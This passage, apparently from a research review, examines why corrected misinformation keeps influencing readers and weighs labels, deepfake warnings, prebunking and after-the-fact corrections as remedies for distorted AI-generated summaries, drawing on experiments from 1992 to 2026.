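Studies of corrections can make two different comparisons, and an average that mixed them would be very hard to interpret. A large difference between corrected and uncorrected readers indicates that the correction helped, while a large difference between corrected readers and people who never saw the claim indicates that the claim still has influence after correction. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, challenged a meta-analysis of 75 studies that had found almost no benefit from correcting false claims about science (d = 0.11). Chan and Albarracin (2025), who conducted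 the meta-analysis, describe in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation* how they combined several lines of research, including work on debunking and on continued influence.

### Five explanations for the same reader

Someone might read the distorted waterworks summary, see a notice withdrawing the claim about the leak, and still think the paint factory should pay. Psychologists have several explanations for this, and more than one could apply to the same person.

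The retraction may have left a causal gap. The leak explained the dead fish, the solvent and the closed intake. A notice that says only that there was no leak leaves all three unexplained, so readers may go on using the leak because they have no other explanation. If this is right, false claims that explain nothing should have little lasting influence, and giving readers a replacement cause, such as the heat, should help a great deal. Both warehouse experiments fit these predictions.

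To correct misinformation, *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* recommends offering an alternative explanation that covers as much as the original claim and is about as complex. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, concludes that debunking works best when it explains in detail why the claim is wrong. Kathleen Hall Jamieson, a co-author of the 2017 meta-analysis, considered it largely ineffective to say only that something is false, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Counterarguments Are Critical to Debunking Misinformation*.

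Another explanation is that readers have already drawn conclusions from the leak, and the correction doesn't undo them. By the time the notice arrives, they may have decided that the factory is careless and the river unsafe, and they may be angry about it. The notice deals with one claim, and revising the rest takes effort. Psychologists call this the model-updating account, after the term "situation model" for a reader's overall picture of an event. Updating might fail because of a causal gap, but it can also fail when a good alternative is available. On this account, the critical moment is when people read the correction, so their picture of the event just afterwards should predict their later answers, and skilled readers should be better at revising it. Old conclusions can't be the whole explanation, though, because Johnson and Seifert had shown in 1992 that people also use retracted information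 for inferences they could only have made after the correction.

Another possible explanation is a failure of retrieval. Readers may have both the leak and its retraction in memory, but a question about the factory brings back the leak automatically and the retraction only with effort. If so, people who remember the retraction should be influenced little by the claim. The warehouse results seem to count against this, since 95% of the students who received the bare retraction in the second experiment recalled it. But people can recall a correction when a researcher asks about corrections and still not think of it when explaining an explosion.

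Familiarity could also mislead readers. Someone who has seen the words "chemical leak" several times may mistake the ease of recognising the idea for a sign of truth. If so, every repetition should strengthen the belief, even one inside the correction. Walter and Tukachinsky's finding about repeated misinformation is consistent with this, although repetition also gives people more opportunities to build on a claim.

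It's also possible that the reader is being sensible. Retractions can be wrong, and a factory can put pressure on a publisher. Imagine a reader who initially puts the chance of a leak at 30%. They think a summary is four times as likely to report a leak if there was one as if there wasn't, so after reading it they should put the chance at 63%. They then see a retraction, which they consider only twice as likely to appear if there was no leak as if there was one. To combine these, they multiply and divide the odds:

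(0.30 / 0.70) × 4 / 2 = 0.86

Odds of 0.86 correspond to a probability of 46%. The retained share is (46 − 30) / (63 − 30), or about half, even though this reader has made no mistake. If distrust explains the effect, people should retain more when they trust the original source and less when they trust the correction. *Continued influence of false accusations in forming impressions of political candidates* (Cohen, Halewicz and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work that fits this prediction well. In that work, excluding people who had forgotten the retraction didn't change the effect, but the effect was notably larger among people who said they didn't believe the retraction.

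A replacement cause should influence even a perfectly rational reader, because strong evidence of arson makes an accident with gas cylinders less likely. We therefore can't tell from the second warehouse experiment whether people needed another explanation for the fire or found the correction more convincing.

However, distrust doesn't justify every case of continued influence. If the newspaper never reported a leak and the summariser added one by mistake, the summary was never evidence of a leak. A reader who accepts this has no reason to let the false claim keep influencing them.

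### When readers learn whom to trust

Hey and colleagues tried to separate updating from retrieval. The accusation against the pharmaceutical company came from either a journalist with a record of accurate reporting or a blogger with a record of misleading people, and so did the retraction. Half of the 435 participants read about each reporter's record just before that reporter's statement. The other half learned about it only after reading the statement and answering nine questions about the situation, such as how risky the water was to drink. Everyone answered the nine questions after the accusation and again after the retraction, so the researchers could track how participants' picture of the event changed.

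When people knew the reporters' records in advance, they agreed more with the accusation if it came from a journalist and less if a journalist withdrew it. These effects accounted for about 14% and 12% of the variation in later agreement, respectively (partial eta squared). When people learned the records afterwards, neither the source of the accusation nor the source of the withdrawal had a detectable effect.

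Retrieval alone does not easily explain this result. Even the participants who learned the records late learned them about 45 minutes before the final questions, so they could have used the information when they answered. The team acknowledges that these participants may have failed to recall it, but considers this very unlikely. The result is also hard to explain if people are just weighing the evidence, because someone who finds out that an accusation came from an unreliable blogger has good reason to reconsider, whenever they find out.

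The researchers also report that participants' understanding of the event after the retraction correlated at .57 with their final answers. I would expect a similar correlation under almost any explanation, because the two sets of questions were related and people's opinions tend to be fairly stable from one hour to the next. The effect of timing is much better evidence for the updating account.

Even that effect may be stronger in the experiment than in ordinary reading. The nine questions encouraged participants to think through the accusation before they knew who had made it. Someone who glances at a news digest probably forms a vaguer impression, which might be easier to revise.

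Among people who knew the records in advance, the picture they had before the retraction still directly influenced their final answers, about as strongly as the picture they had afterwards. Hey and colleagues conclude that the earlier picture remained accessible in memory even after people revised it. If so, retrieval may still help determine which picture people use, even though it can't explain the main finding.

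### What readers' eyes do at a correction

Questionnaires can't show whether people skim a correction. Wong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, recorded the eye movements of 74 Australian students as they read 12 short news stories in two parts. The first part gave a cause, for example that someone had deliberately lit a bushfire. The second either left that cause unchanged, replaced it with another such as lightning, or replaced it and reminded readers of the original claim. Participants then answered questions about what could be inferred from the story, such as whether it would be lawful to punish someone for the fire.

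On a scale from 0 to 1, reliance on the original cause averaged 0.70 without a correction, 0.55 with a correction that gave a new cause, and 0.49 with a new cause and a reminder. Because everyone read the original claim about every story, there is no baseline for readers who never saw it, so the results don't show what share of the claim's influence remained after correction.

The readers noticed the corrections. They spent longer on the second part when it contained one, even after the researchers allowed for its extra length, and less time on unrelated details at the beginning and end. When the correction included a reminder, they read faster (219 words a minute instead of 210), and more of them could later report that the cause had changed (53% instead of 32%). This suggests that a reminder makes it easier to connect the old claim with the new one, as the updating account would predict.

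But besides repeating the claim, the reminder stated that the authorities had ruled out arson, while the version without a reminder only gave lightning as the cause. The explicit denial may have produced some or all of the benefit.

Better readers relied less on corrected claims, which also fits the updating account. Working memory, the ability to hold and use several pieces of information at once, made no difference. Wong and colleagues take this as evidence against theories that corrected claims keep influencing people because they fail to integrate the correction. I think that goes too far, because the two memory tests had reliabilities of only .31 and .35, meaning that scores on one half of a test poorly predicted scores on the other half. Tests this noisy would probably miss a real connection. But Wong and colleagues are right that the results also give little support to the retrieval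 and familiarity accounts, since repeating the false claim did no harm.

The two 2026 studies suggest that incomplete updating is the main explanation, and most of the evidence for this comes from the timing experiment. The causal gap is compatible with this explanation and helps explain why updating fails. Neither study rules out a smaller role for memory or distrust.

### False accusations against people

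The effect is less reliable when the retracted claim concerns a person's character. *Did he or didn't he?* (Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with about 300 participants each, and includes all three groups needed to calculate a retained share. Participants read 27 statements about a man named John. Most were neutral, but one accused him of something bad, and for some participants a later statement withdrew the accusation. Other information made the accusation more plausible. For example, people who read that John had kicked his dog in the head also read that he had gone to the vet about the dog's head injury.

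| Accusation | Retained share, likability | Retained share, inferences |
|---|---|---|
| Had an affair with his best friend's wife | 20% | 6% |
| Kicked his dog in the head | 21% | 12% |
| Cut down his neighbours' tree | −12% | 1% |

These shares are calculated from the differences between groups that the researchers report. Of the remaining effects, only those of the dog accusation were statistically significant. The affair accusation kept almost the same share of its effect on likability, but that effect was only half as large to begin with, so what remained was harder to detect. When the team pooled its experiments, it could not establish a lasting effect or rule out a small one.

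The tree experiment is a problem for the causal-gap explanation. After the retraction, participants still knew that the tree was gone and that John now had a clear view of the river. They stopped blaming him even though nobody told them who had cut it down.

Cohen and colleagues found a much more consistent effect with fictional political candidates. In two experiments, with 437 and 517 participants in the main analyses, people read mock social media posts that accused some candidates of misconduct and then refuted the accusation. Participants still rated these candidates lower than candidates who had faced no accusation (d = −0.56 and −0.50 immediately afterwards). Part of the effect remained two days later. Because each person rated both kinds of candidate, these effect sizes aren't directly comparable with those from separate groups.

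The study is also one of the better tests of whether the effect comes from failing to retrieve the refutation. The effect remained when the researchers analysed only candidates whose posts, including the refutation, people later recognised correctly (d = −0.33 and −0.41 on the immediate ratings). Forgetting the refutation therefore can't be the main cause, although many participants had too few correct answers for this analysis.

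It isn't clear why candidates fared worse than John. Mickelberg and colleagues suggest that a retracted accusation lasts when it fits what people already believe. In an experiment by Thorson, for instance, a corrected allegation about campaign money continued to hurt politicians only if they belonged to the party the participant opposed. Many people may expect misconduct from politicians in general. Cohen and colleagues also asked participants to keep track of many candidates, which may have made it harder for them to revise their views. Their design could also detect smaller effects.

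The company in the waterworks story falls between these cases because it can have a good or bad reputation, like a person, but the accusation against it also explains an event.

### Corrections that backfire

A correction backfires if it leaves people believing the false claim more than they would have without it. In the waterworks example, agreement on the 1 to 7 scale would rise from 5 to, say, 5.5, and the retained share would exceed 100%. If corrections to AI summaries had this effect, it would be better not to issue them.

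Repeating a false claim in its correction usually seems to help, although familiarity is the most obvious way the claim could keep influencing people. A notice that there was no chemical leak, for example, has to mention a chemical leak. Repetition helped in the bushfire experiment, and Wong and colleagues cite reviews that reach the same conclusion. They also list a 2023 study by Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson that failed to reproduce backfire effects with vaccine misinformation.

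*Debriefing works* followed up participants in a fake news experiment a week after researchers had explained in detail which stories were false. Participants found the debunked stories less believable than false stories they had never seen, the opposite of a familiarity backfire. They were more likely to report remembering the events in the debunked stories, but they no longer believed most of these memories.

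Backfire may still occur for some people or topics, but it appears to be rare. More often, a correction works only partly. In the warehouse study, students who received the bare retraction mentioned paint and gas slightly more often than those who received no correction (3.71 times compared with 3.47), but with only about 20 people in a group, a difference that small is little evidence of backfire.

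### Predictions for AI summaries

AI summaries differ from the stories in these experiments in ways that should matter. They are short and fluent, and people often read them before the source or instead of it. The table gives predictions rather than findings.

| Explanation | Prediction for a distorted AI summary | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Causal gap | A false cause will last longer than a wrong date or figure. Readers who haven't seen the source will have no other cause to fall back on. | Naming the real cause |
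| Failed updating | People who read the summary first will interpret later articles in light of it. Learning afterwards that an AI wrote it will change little. | An early correction that also covers conclusions drawn from the error |
| Retrieval | Readers will forget a notice that they see apart from the summary, and the claim will return without it. | A reminder when people make a decision |
| Familiarity | A false claim will seem truer if several summaries repeat it in similar words. | Avoiding unnecessary repetition of the claim |
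| Reasonable distrust | Readers will retain more if they trust the summariser more than whoever corrects it. | Showing the relevant passage from the source |

The shortness of summaries could make a retraction either less or more effective. The waterworks summary offers one cause and little else, so withdrawing that cause leaves almost nothing of the story. But a reader who spends ten seconds on three sentences has less time to draw conclusions than someone who works through 13 messages about a fire. A bare retraction should work less well for summaries than for long articles if the causal gap matters more, and better if the conclusions readers draw matter more. An experiment could test this by putting the same false cause in texts of different lengths.

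Fluent writing should make a false cause easier to understand and to fit into a coherent explanation. On the familiarity account, it might also make the claim feel truer from the start. But a correction can be just as fluent, so even if fluency increases the claim's original effect, it isn't clear whether it would also increase the share of that effect that remains after correction.

Reading order matters most in the updating account. When Hey and colleagues withheld a reporter's record, participants accepted the accusation about as readily as when they had reason to trust the reporter. Readers who miss a small AI label may likewise accept the summary, and they may learn that an AI wrote it too late to change what they believe.

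For a reader who never opened the source, much depends on who makes the correction. If the paint factory denies the leak, the reader has one party's word against another's and may reasonably remain somewhat suspicious. If the company that runs the summariser admits that its system made up the leak, that reason for suspicion largely disappears. The finding that corrections work better when they come from the source of the misinformation also suggests that an operator's admission should leave a smaller retained share than the same correction from the factory, provided that readers believe the operator is acting freely.

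## Warnings, labels and checks before or during reading

In the experiment with the journalist and the blogger, people used a reporter's record only if they learned about it before reading the reporter's claims. If AI summaries work the same way, a message before or during reading should help more than one afterward. The measures below range from the vaguest, a note that an AI wrote the text, to the most demanding, in which readers look for the errors themselves.

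Much of the best evidence comes from studies of deepfakes, realistic AI-made or AI-altered videos of people saying or doing things they never said or did. Viewers who are warned about a deepfake confession can ignore all of it because all of it is false, but most sentences in a faulty summary are true, so a reader who ignored the whole summary would lose a lot of good information. Some experiments use text, but mostly articles and policy messages rather than summaries.

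### Labels that name an AI as the author

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author.

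On average, the messages moved support for the policies by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Labeling the author as an AI made almost no difference, although 94.6% of the people who were told this believed it. The views of people who saw the label shifted by 0.11 points more than those of people who saw no label, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.73 points less to 1.96 points more. The label therefore removed at most about 18% of the effect, and quite possibly none. It also didn't change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they intended to share it.

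The label described the AI as an expert, which may have offset some distrust. The researchers had also corrected the factual errors in the messages, so readers had less to distrust. But in the car crash experiment, where the summary named the wrong road sign, simply telling readers that an AI wrote the summary didn't help either.

Readers can also miss a label. Hedrih (2026), in *Marking an informational text as AI-generated does not influence its ratings*, describes a German experiment with a short text about nutrition. Only about 42% of those who read the version with an AI label reported that it had mentioned a source, and the label hardly affected their ratings. Making labels more prominent would stop readers from missing them, but the policy experiment suggests this wouldn't achieve much, since nearly everyone in it knew what the label said.

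Labels have more effect on images. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 7,579 Americans. Participants saw social media posts with AI-generated images that fact-checkers or journalists had already identified as misleading. In the first experiment, labeling the image as AI-generated lowered belief in the post's claims by 0.14 standard deviations, and labeling it as manipulated lowered belief by 0.27. In the second, a label that mentioned both AI and the risk of being misled lowered belief by 0.34.

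The difference between text and images makes sense. A photograph is evidence of an event because a camera was there, so learning that an AI made the picture removes the main reason to believe it. But an argument can still be good, and a summary accurate, if an AI wrote it.

### A faked confession

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested much more detailed warnings in the three preregistered experiments of *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*. The second experiment is one of the few in this field with all the groups needed to calculate a retained share.

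In the first experiment, 175 Americans read about John Carter, a fictional local government official, and watched a one-minute video that appeared to have been filmed secretly in a bar. Seventy-five of them watched a deepfake in which Carter admitted taking a bribe. Before it started, they read that it had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake video", along with a short explanation of the term. The other 100, the control group, watched a version in which slot machine noise covered the incriminating words.

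Everyone then rated whether Carter was guilty of a crime, from −3 (definitely not) to 3 (definitely yes), with 0 labelled "impossible to say". The warned group averaged 0.87 and the control group −0.40. Warned viewers also considered Carter less suitable for public office. The experiment shows that some influence remained, but it can't show how much the warning removed because nobody saw the deepfake without one.

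The second experiment, with 275 Americans, filled that gap. It also added a general warning to "be aware of the existence of deepfake videos", which didn't mention the one participants were about to see. Some participants instead watched a real video of an actor playing Carter, using the same script, and some of them were also warned.

| Video | Warning | Guilt rating | Rating of the video as a deepfake | Judged Carter guilty because of the video |
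|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confession covered by noise | None | −0.29 | 0.00 | 10.4% |
| Deepfake | None | 2.14 | 0.27 | 86.5% |
| Deepfake | General | 0.73 | 0.18 | 62.5% |
| Deepfake | Specific | 0.62 | 1.88 | 47.1% |
| Real | None | 2.18 | 0.33 | 89.7% |
| Real | General | 1.49 | −0.18 | 82.1% |
| Real | Specific | 1.29 | 0.97 | 65.8% |

The retained share after the specific warning is

R = (0.62 − (−0.29)) / (2.14 − (−0.29)) = 0.91 / 2.43 = 37%

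The warning thus removed nearly two thirds of the deepfake's effect. The estimate that 37% remained is imprecise because the warned group had only 34 people. The reported statistics imply a range of roughly 9% to 66%, even if we treat the size of the original effect as exactly known. The retained share rises to 48% if we use the percentages in the last column instead of the ratings.

The general warning did almost as well on the guilt ratings, with a retained share of 42%, even though it had no effect on whether people thought the video was fake. Clark and Lewandowsky suggest that it made people less certain about video in general. However, only 40 people saw the deepfake after this warning. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) found that a similar notice, a simple disclaimer about AI-generated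 information, did not reduce the influence of a misleading written article. The standing notice under a Google overview is much more like that disclaimer than like a warning shown just before a video.

For the third experiment, Clark and Lewandowsky recruited 223 people in Britain and replaced the corrupt official with Amelia Palmer, a fictional vegan influencer. In a two-minute video, she confessed to her followers that someone had seen her eating meat. This time the researchers trained an AI system on three minutes of footage of the actor and had it generate the whole deepfake.

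The specific warning again helped only partly. Among people who saw the deepfake, 87.5% of those not given the warning judged from the video that Palmer had eaten the burger, compared with 56.0% of those given it. The average rating after the warning was 1.04, compared with 2.00 among people who saw the real video without a warning. No group watched a video without the confession, so the baseline is unknown. If it were zero, about half of the video's effect would have remained after the warning.

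### Viewers who knew that the video was fake

Some people didn't believe the warning, but this explains only part of the effect. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 warned viewers accepted that the video was a deepfake. Of these, 53.8% still judged Carter guilty based on what he said in it, compared with 12.0% of the control group.

The other experiments gave similar results. In the second experiment, 47 people who had received either kind of warning accepted that the deepfake was fake, but 44.7% of them still relied on it. Their average guilt rating of 0.43 corresponds to a retained share of 30%, not much lower than the 37% for everyone who received the specific warning. In the third, half of the 30 people who accepted the warning still relied on the confession.

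Clark and Lewandowsky raise an important objection to their own study. Carter is a fictional character, and the deepfake is a fiction inside his fictional world. Participants had to imagine a real Carter who never confessed, then judge him using only what was known about him. Some may have lost track of this and answered as they would about a film villain, whom viewers consider guilty even though they know an actor played the part.

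The researchers reply that people's written explanations dealt with the evidence inside the story and showed no sign of this confusion. That is reassuring but not conclusive, because someone who writes that Carter "admitted it" could be either ignoring the warning or following the plot.

The team's check for inattentive participants may also have inflated the effect. People who saw the confession had to remember where Carter said the money was hidden, which he revealed in the last few seconds. Viewers who believed the warning and stopped listening would probably have failed this check, so the researchers would have excluded the people on whom the warning worked best.

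The problem of nested fiction doesn't arise when an AI summary describes real events. A reader who learns that the leak at the waterworks never happened doesn't have to imagine a second waterworks. After a warning, a distorted summary might therefore influence readers less than the false information did in these experiments, but nobody has tested this.

### A fake witness with a bad reputation

In a follow-up, *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) used much larger samples and a different kind of accusation. They asked whether a warning works better if viewers also have a reason to distrust the person in the video.

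In the first experiment, 1,250 people in Britain read a 400-word briefing about a hit-and-run accident. About a fifth saw nothing else. The rest then watched a deepfake podcast clip in which a woman said she had seen the driver, a local politician named Christian Whittaker. Before watching, half of these viewers read that someone had flagged the video as a deepfake and that its content was therefore likely to be false.

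The witness had either a British or an Indian accent. Earlier research had found that listeners often trust foreign accents less, so the team expected the Indian accent to weaken the accusation. Instead, viewers thought the Indian-accented version was less likely to be fake and rated Whittaker as more guilty after watching it. British listeners may find it easier to hear flaws in a synthetic British voice.

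In the second experiment, with another 1,250 people, a voiceover introduced the witness as either a respected family doctor or a publicity-seeking socialite with fraud convictions. The bad reputation and the warning each lowered guilt ratings, but the warning made less difference when the witness had a bad reputation. Together, the two cut the video's effect by about half, compared with a video of the doctor shown without a warning.

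The published test statistics also allow a rough estimate of the warning's effect on its own. The retained share was about 60% in the first experiment. In the second, it was about two thirds when the witness was a doctor and nearly four fifths when she was a fraudster.

By the same calculation, the witness's reputation still affected warned viewers about half as much as unwarned ones. This is hard to justify, because if the woman never made the accusation, it shouldn't matter whether she is a doctor or a fraudster. Many warned viewers must have kept treating the clip as testimony to some extent.

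These retained shares are higher than the 37% for Carter's confession, although that figure is so imprecise that the true values could be the same. The wording may have contributed to the difference, since "likely to be false" leaves more room for belief than a flat statement that the video is a deepfake. Another reason may be that somebody must have driven the car and the briefing named no other suspect, so rejecting the accusation left part of the event unexplained. Spearing, Norgard and colleagues also offer this explanation. Rejecting the Carter video left no such gap, because the bribe existed only in the video.

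Warning readers that the waterworks summary gives a false cause would leave the same kind of gap, unless the warning also gave the right cause. It would then be a correction given early.

### Explaining in advance how a source misleads

Prebunking doesn't require anyone to find the error in a particular item, but readers have to apply the lesson themselves. *Active Inoculation Against AI-Generated Misinformation* reports an experiment in which 400 people each read one of two articles. One was neutral, and the other, written by an AI, gave a misleading account of the risks of nanoparticles in sunscreen. Before reading the misleading article, some participants read an explanation of how AI-generated information can mislead, while others read the explanation and completed an educational activity.

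Both versions lowered trust in AI-generated information and reduced the article's influence on beliefs about sunscreen. The version with the activity had a larger effect, but the article still had some influence. In the 2025 study by Spearing, Gile and colleagues, an inoculation also lowered trust in AI but did not reduce the article's influence. Readers can apparently become more suspicious of AI in general without applying that suspicion to the text they are reading. Practising on an example may help them apply it.

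A warning about political bias had a clearer effect. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT, running GPT-4.1, about an economic misconception they held, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. The researchers instructed ChatGPT to persuade people of the view most academic economists hold, without inventing evidence. Over three rounds of conversation, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a 0-to-4 scale.

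Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards sources friendly to the party they opposed. After this warning, agreement with the misconception fell by only 0.93 points. A stronger warning added a photograph and facts linking the head of OpenAI to the opposing party, and agreement fell by 0.86 points. This drop was 28% smaller than without a warning (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). Among people who had strongly agreed with the misconception, the share who completely abandoned it dropped from 34.4% to 22.1%.

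This result is some of the best evidence that a short message about a source can change what people later believe, as well as what they say about the source. A more even-handed notice, which said that AI systems may still show bias despite efforts to prevent it, weakened persuasion significantly less than the partisan warnings did. People seem to discount a source more readily when they know which way it leans, and knowing this also lets them try to adjust for the slant.

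The effect might be smaller for summaries. Participants who received the stronger warning wrote more to the chatbot and argued with it more, and they were no more likely to disengage. Readers can't argue with a summary, although they could still think of objections. The warning also worked by appealing to party loyalty, which has little bearing on a topic such as a closed waterworks.

The International Panel on the Information Environment, a consortium of researchers, reviewed this kind of evidence more broadly, combining 60 effects from 24 publications with 33,801 participants, according to the Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report*. Valenzuela and Herasimenka (2026), who describe the results for the Panel in *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods*, call preventive information the only measure that works consistently. They report that it reduced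 how credible people found misinformation by 0.17 to 0.43 standard deviations. Preventive information includes explanations of how AI generates text, reminders that it makes mistakes and prompts to think about accuracy. The effects of labels varied far more, and a badly designed label could have no effect or backfire.

### Rating a text as less credible and relying on it less

The Panel recommends preventive information, while Clark and Lewandowsky conclude that warnings do not adequately protect people. The conclusions may differ because the studies measured different things. The Panel's figures concern ratings of credibility and accuracy, whereas Clark and Lewandowsky asked for a judgement that people could base on the video. A warned reader might rate a text low for credibility and still use it.

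Experiments that measured both outcomes in the same people can test this. The table shows how much each warning or label lowered each outcome, in standard deviations. The figures for the fake witness are approximate because they were converted from the published test statistics.

| Experiment | Rating of the item or source | Belief or judgement based on it |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading AI images, any label (Wittenberg and colleagues, second experiment) | 0.34 (credibility of the image) | 0.25 (belief in the claim) |
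| Fake witness, first experiment | 0.80 (reliability of the information) | 0.76 (guilt of the politician) |
| Fake witness, second experiment | 0.51 (reliability of the information) | 0.50 (guilt of the politician) |
| Chatbot with partisan warning, stronger version | 0.31 (persuasiveness of the chatbot) | 0.22 (agreement with the misconception) |

Ratings of the source fall slightly more than beliefs do, but the gap is much too small to explain the disagreement. Authorship labels on policy messages fit the same pattern, since they changed neither accuracy ratings nor attitudes. Behaviour may change even less. In the image experiment, labels lowered people's stated willingness to share the post by only 0.11 standard deviations.

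Warnings can affect people's belief that an item is fake differently from their reliance on it. The warning about the fake witness raised that belief by about 1.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.9 in the second, far more than it lowered the guilt ratings. By contrast, Carter's viewers relied less on the video after the general warning but did not become more convinced that it was fake. Asking only whether people recognised a deepfake would therefore be a poor way to measure how well a warning protects them.

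Most of the disagreement comes from judging warnings by different standards. The Panel asks whether a warning makes a difference, while Clark and Lewandowsky ask whether it removes the whole effect. Both conclusions would be correct about the first experiment with the fake witness. The warning lowered guilt ratings by about three quarters of a standard deviation, well above the top of the Panel's range, but the video had raised them by nearly two standard deviations, so more than half of its effect remained.

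For the same reason, the Panel's range is not directly comparable with the 0.25 standard deviations by which one-sided search summaries shifted attitudes. Comparing them would suggest that a simple reminder could eliminate the effect of slant. A warning probably removes some fraction of a text's influence, so it removes less when the text has little influence to begin with. In these experiments, the fraction ranges from around zero for authorship labels to roughly 60% for the specific warning about Carter.

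### Doubt about accurate content

Warnings can also make people doubt things that are true. In *Echoes of Doubt*, Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025) showed some of their 897 Canadian participants a two-minute video on how people can use ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney to produce political disinformation. All participants then judged whether the events in eight news items had happened. Four items were genuine and four were AI-generated fakes.

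Participants who had watched the video called more items fake than those who had seen no video, with an odds ratio of 1.16. For someone who would otherwise have called half the items fake, this raises the share to about 54%. The increase was much the same for genuine and fake news. People were barely better than chance at telling the two apart to begin with, and the video did not make them any better.

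The increase is small, and a separate analysis of people's general tendency to answer "fake" found no reliable difference between the groups. Still, it shows why a general warning can't be called successful just because belief in false items falls. The problem is worse when the summariser is usually right. In the large count of Google overviews, the cited pages supported 89% of the claims. If a general warning lowered confidence in every claim equally, readers would become more doubtful of eight supported claims for every unsupported one.

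The chatbot experiment shows the same drawback with much larger effects. The chatbot was correcting misconceptions, and the warning about its political bias made people less likely to accept the corrections. Someone who wants to stop the public from believing an accurate summary could use the same kind of warning.

Specific warnings, if accurate, limit the damage to the items that carry them. In the Carter experiment, a false warning on the real video lowered guilt ratings from 2.18 to 1.29. A politician caught on camera could therefore gain a good deal by calling the recording a deepfake, and a company could try the same with an accurate summary of its accident record. The doubt may also spread to nearby material. People warned about the fake witness rated the separate voiceover that introduced her as less reliable.

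Clark and Lewandowsky recommend avoiding general warnings about deepfakes. For summaries, this seems too strict if it leaves readers with no notice at all, since they should know that a machine wrote the text and might have made mistakes. But such a notice will probably offer little protection.

### Checking the summary for errors

The most demanding measure is to have readers check the text. Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues tested this with material very similar to an AI summary. The 432 participants read an accurate account of a domestic-violence incident. A day later, they read an AI-generated police report about it that was either accurate or contained misinformation. They then took memory tests and rated their impressions of the incident.

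The misleading report impaired participants' memory and changed their view of what had happened, especially if they identified strongly with the police. The researchers tried two safeguards, active error monitoring, in which people reviewed the report to find mistakes, and watching footage from the officer's body camera. Both were "largely effective" at reducing the harm, but Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) call the protection partial in a conference abstract that apparently describes the same work.

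Even the cautious version is encouraging. Participants were at the same disadvantage as those in the car crash study, since they read the misleading text a day after the event. But they had a task to carry out, unlike readers who see only an authorship label.

Error monitoring probably worked partly because participants had already read an accurate account and could check details against it, if they still remembered it. Most readers of a search overview have no such knowledge. If someone told them to look for mistakes in the waterworks summary, they would find three plausible sentences. They might catch an internal contradiction or an exaggerated phrase, but they could hardly notice that the summary had left out the inspectors.

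### Why the source can succeed where a notice fails

Readers who go back to the source get information that a notice leaves out. The newspaper report on the waterworks gives the real cause, the level of solvent and the result of the inspection together. A notice would need several sentences to cover all this, and its writer would first have to find every problem, which is hard when omissions are as common as they were in the health overviews.

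Readers who compare a summary with its source can also see a distortion for themselves, whereas a notice requires them to trust an unknown person over a text that seemed convincing. In the first Carter experiment, the researchers asked people who thought the deepfake was fake to explain why. Only 42.3% mentioned the warning, even though everyone in the group had just read it, while 61.5% pointed to something in the video, such as a visual defect. In the experiment with the vegan influencer, the figures were 20% and 80%. People apparently give more weight to flaws they can see than to a warning.

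Comparing the summary with its source also shows the reader which part is wrong. They can then reject the claim about the leak and still believe the true statement that the intake has closed, whereas after a general notice they can only lower their confidence in everything. Checking is therefore the only measure discussed here that could reduce belief in errors but not in accurate content, although the researchers would need to test its effect on belief in accurate content separately.

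But looking at the source doesn't always correct a false impression. *Believing is Seeing* (Jones, Crozier and Strange, 2017) reports two experiments in which participants watched body-camera footage, read an officer's report containing misleading information, or did both. According to Discover, the report misled people even when the footage didn't support it, and more so if they identified with the police. People may see in the footage what the report has led them to expect.

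This is hard to reconcile with the success of the footage in the newer experiment. The footage may have worked there because participants had read an accurate account the day before and already had a correct version of events in mind. The kind of error probably matters too. Footage can clearly show that someone's right hand was empty when a report says it held a knife, but it is much less able to disprove a claim about something that happened off camera or a description of a person as aggressive.

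Reading a summary before a written source could cause a similar problem, and *First Impressions* did not settle whether reviews fully undo the effect of a misleading summary that people read first. A reader who already suspects the paint factory may pay more attention to the old fine than to the inspection. Reading the source first would avoid this but would lose most of the time the summary was supposed to save.

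Checking only the claims that matter for a decision takes less effort than checking everything. Someone about to sign a petition against the paint factory could look up who said there was a leak, and would find that nobody did. This works only if the summary links to a page that supports the claim, and Google's overviews often didn't in Oumi's test.

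## Corrections given after reading

Most people who read a distorted summary won't check it against the source, and nobody can warn them about an error before it is found, so the operator or a publisher has to correct it after people have read it. The closest test of such a correction is in the second experiment of the 2025 study by Spearing, Gile and colleagues, which also found that a disclaimer and an inoculation did little against a misleading AI-written article.

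### A misleading article about tax cuts

The article argued for trickle-down economics, the idea that lower taxes for companies and the rich eventually benefit everyone. In pilot tests, most people had heard of the idea but didn't know it in detail or have a firm opinion of it. For the first experiment, with 603 Americans, the researchers asked ChatGPT for a one-sided case and edited two of its answers into a 529-word article. For the second, with 620 Americans, they asked it for 20 misleading statements and built a shorter article around the seven that a separate group found most persuasive. For one of these, ChatGPT invented a Professor Michael Roberts, a conference where he spoke, and the figure he gave there, a 30% rise in innovation and patent filings due to tax incentives for start-ups.

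Each experiment had six groups of about 100 people. A control group read a harmless text, either a story about a retiring radio host or three neutral statements about economics. The other five groups read the misleading article. One of them saw the name of a human author, Alex Kennedy, above it, and four saw ChatGPT's name. Each experiment used three of the ChatGPT groups to test other messages, and the fourth received nothing else.

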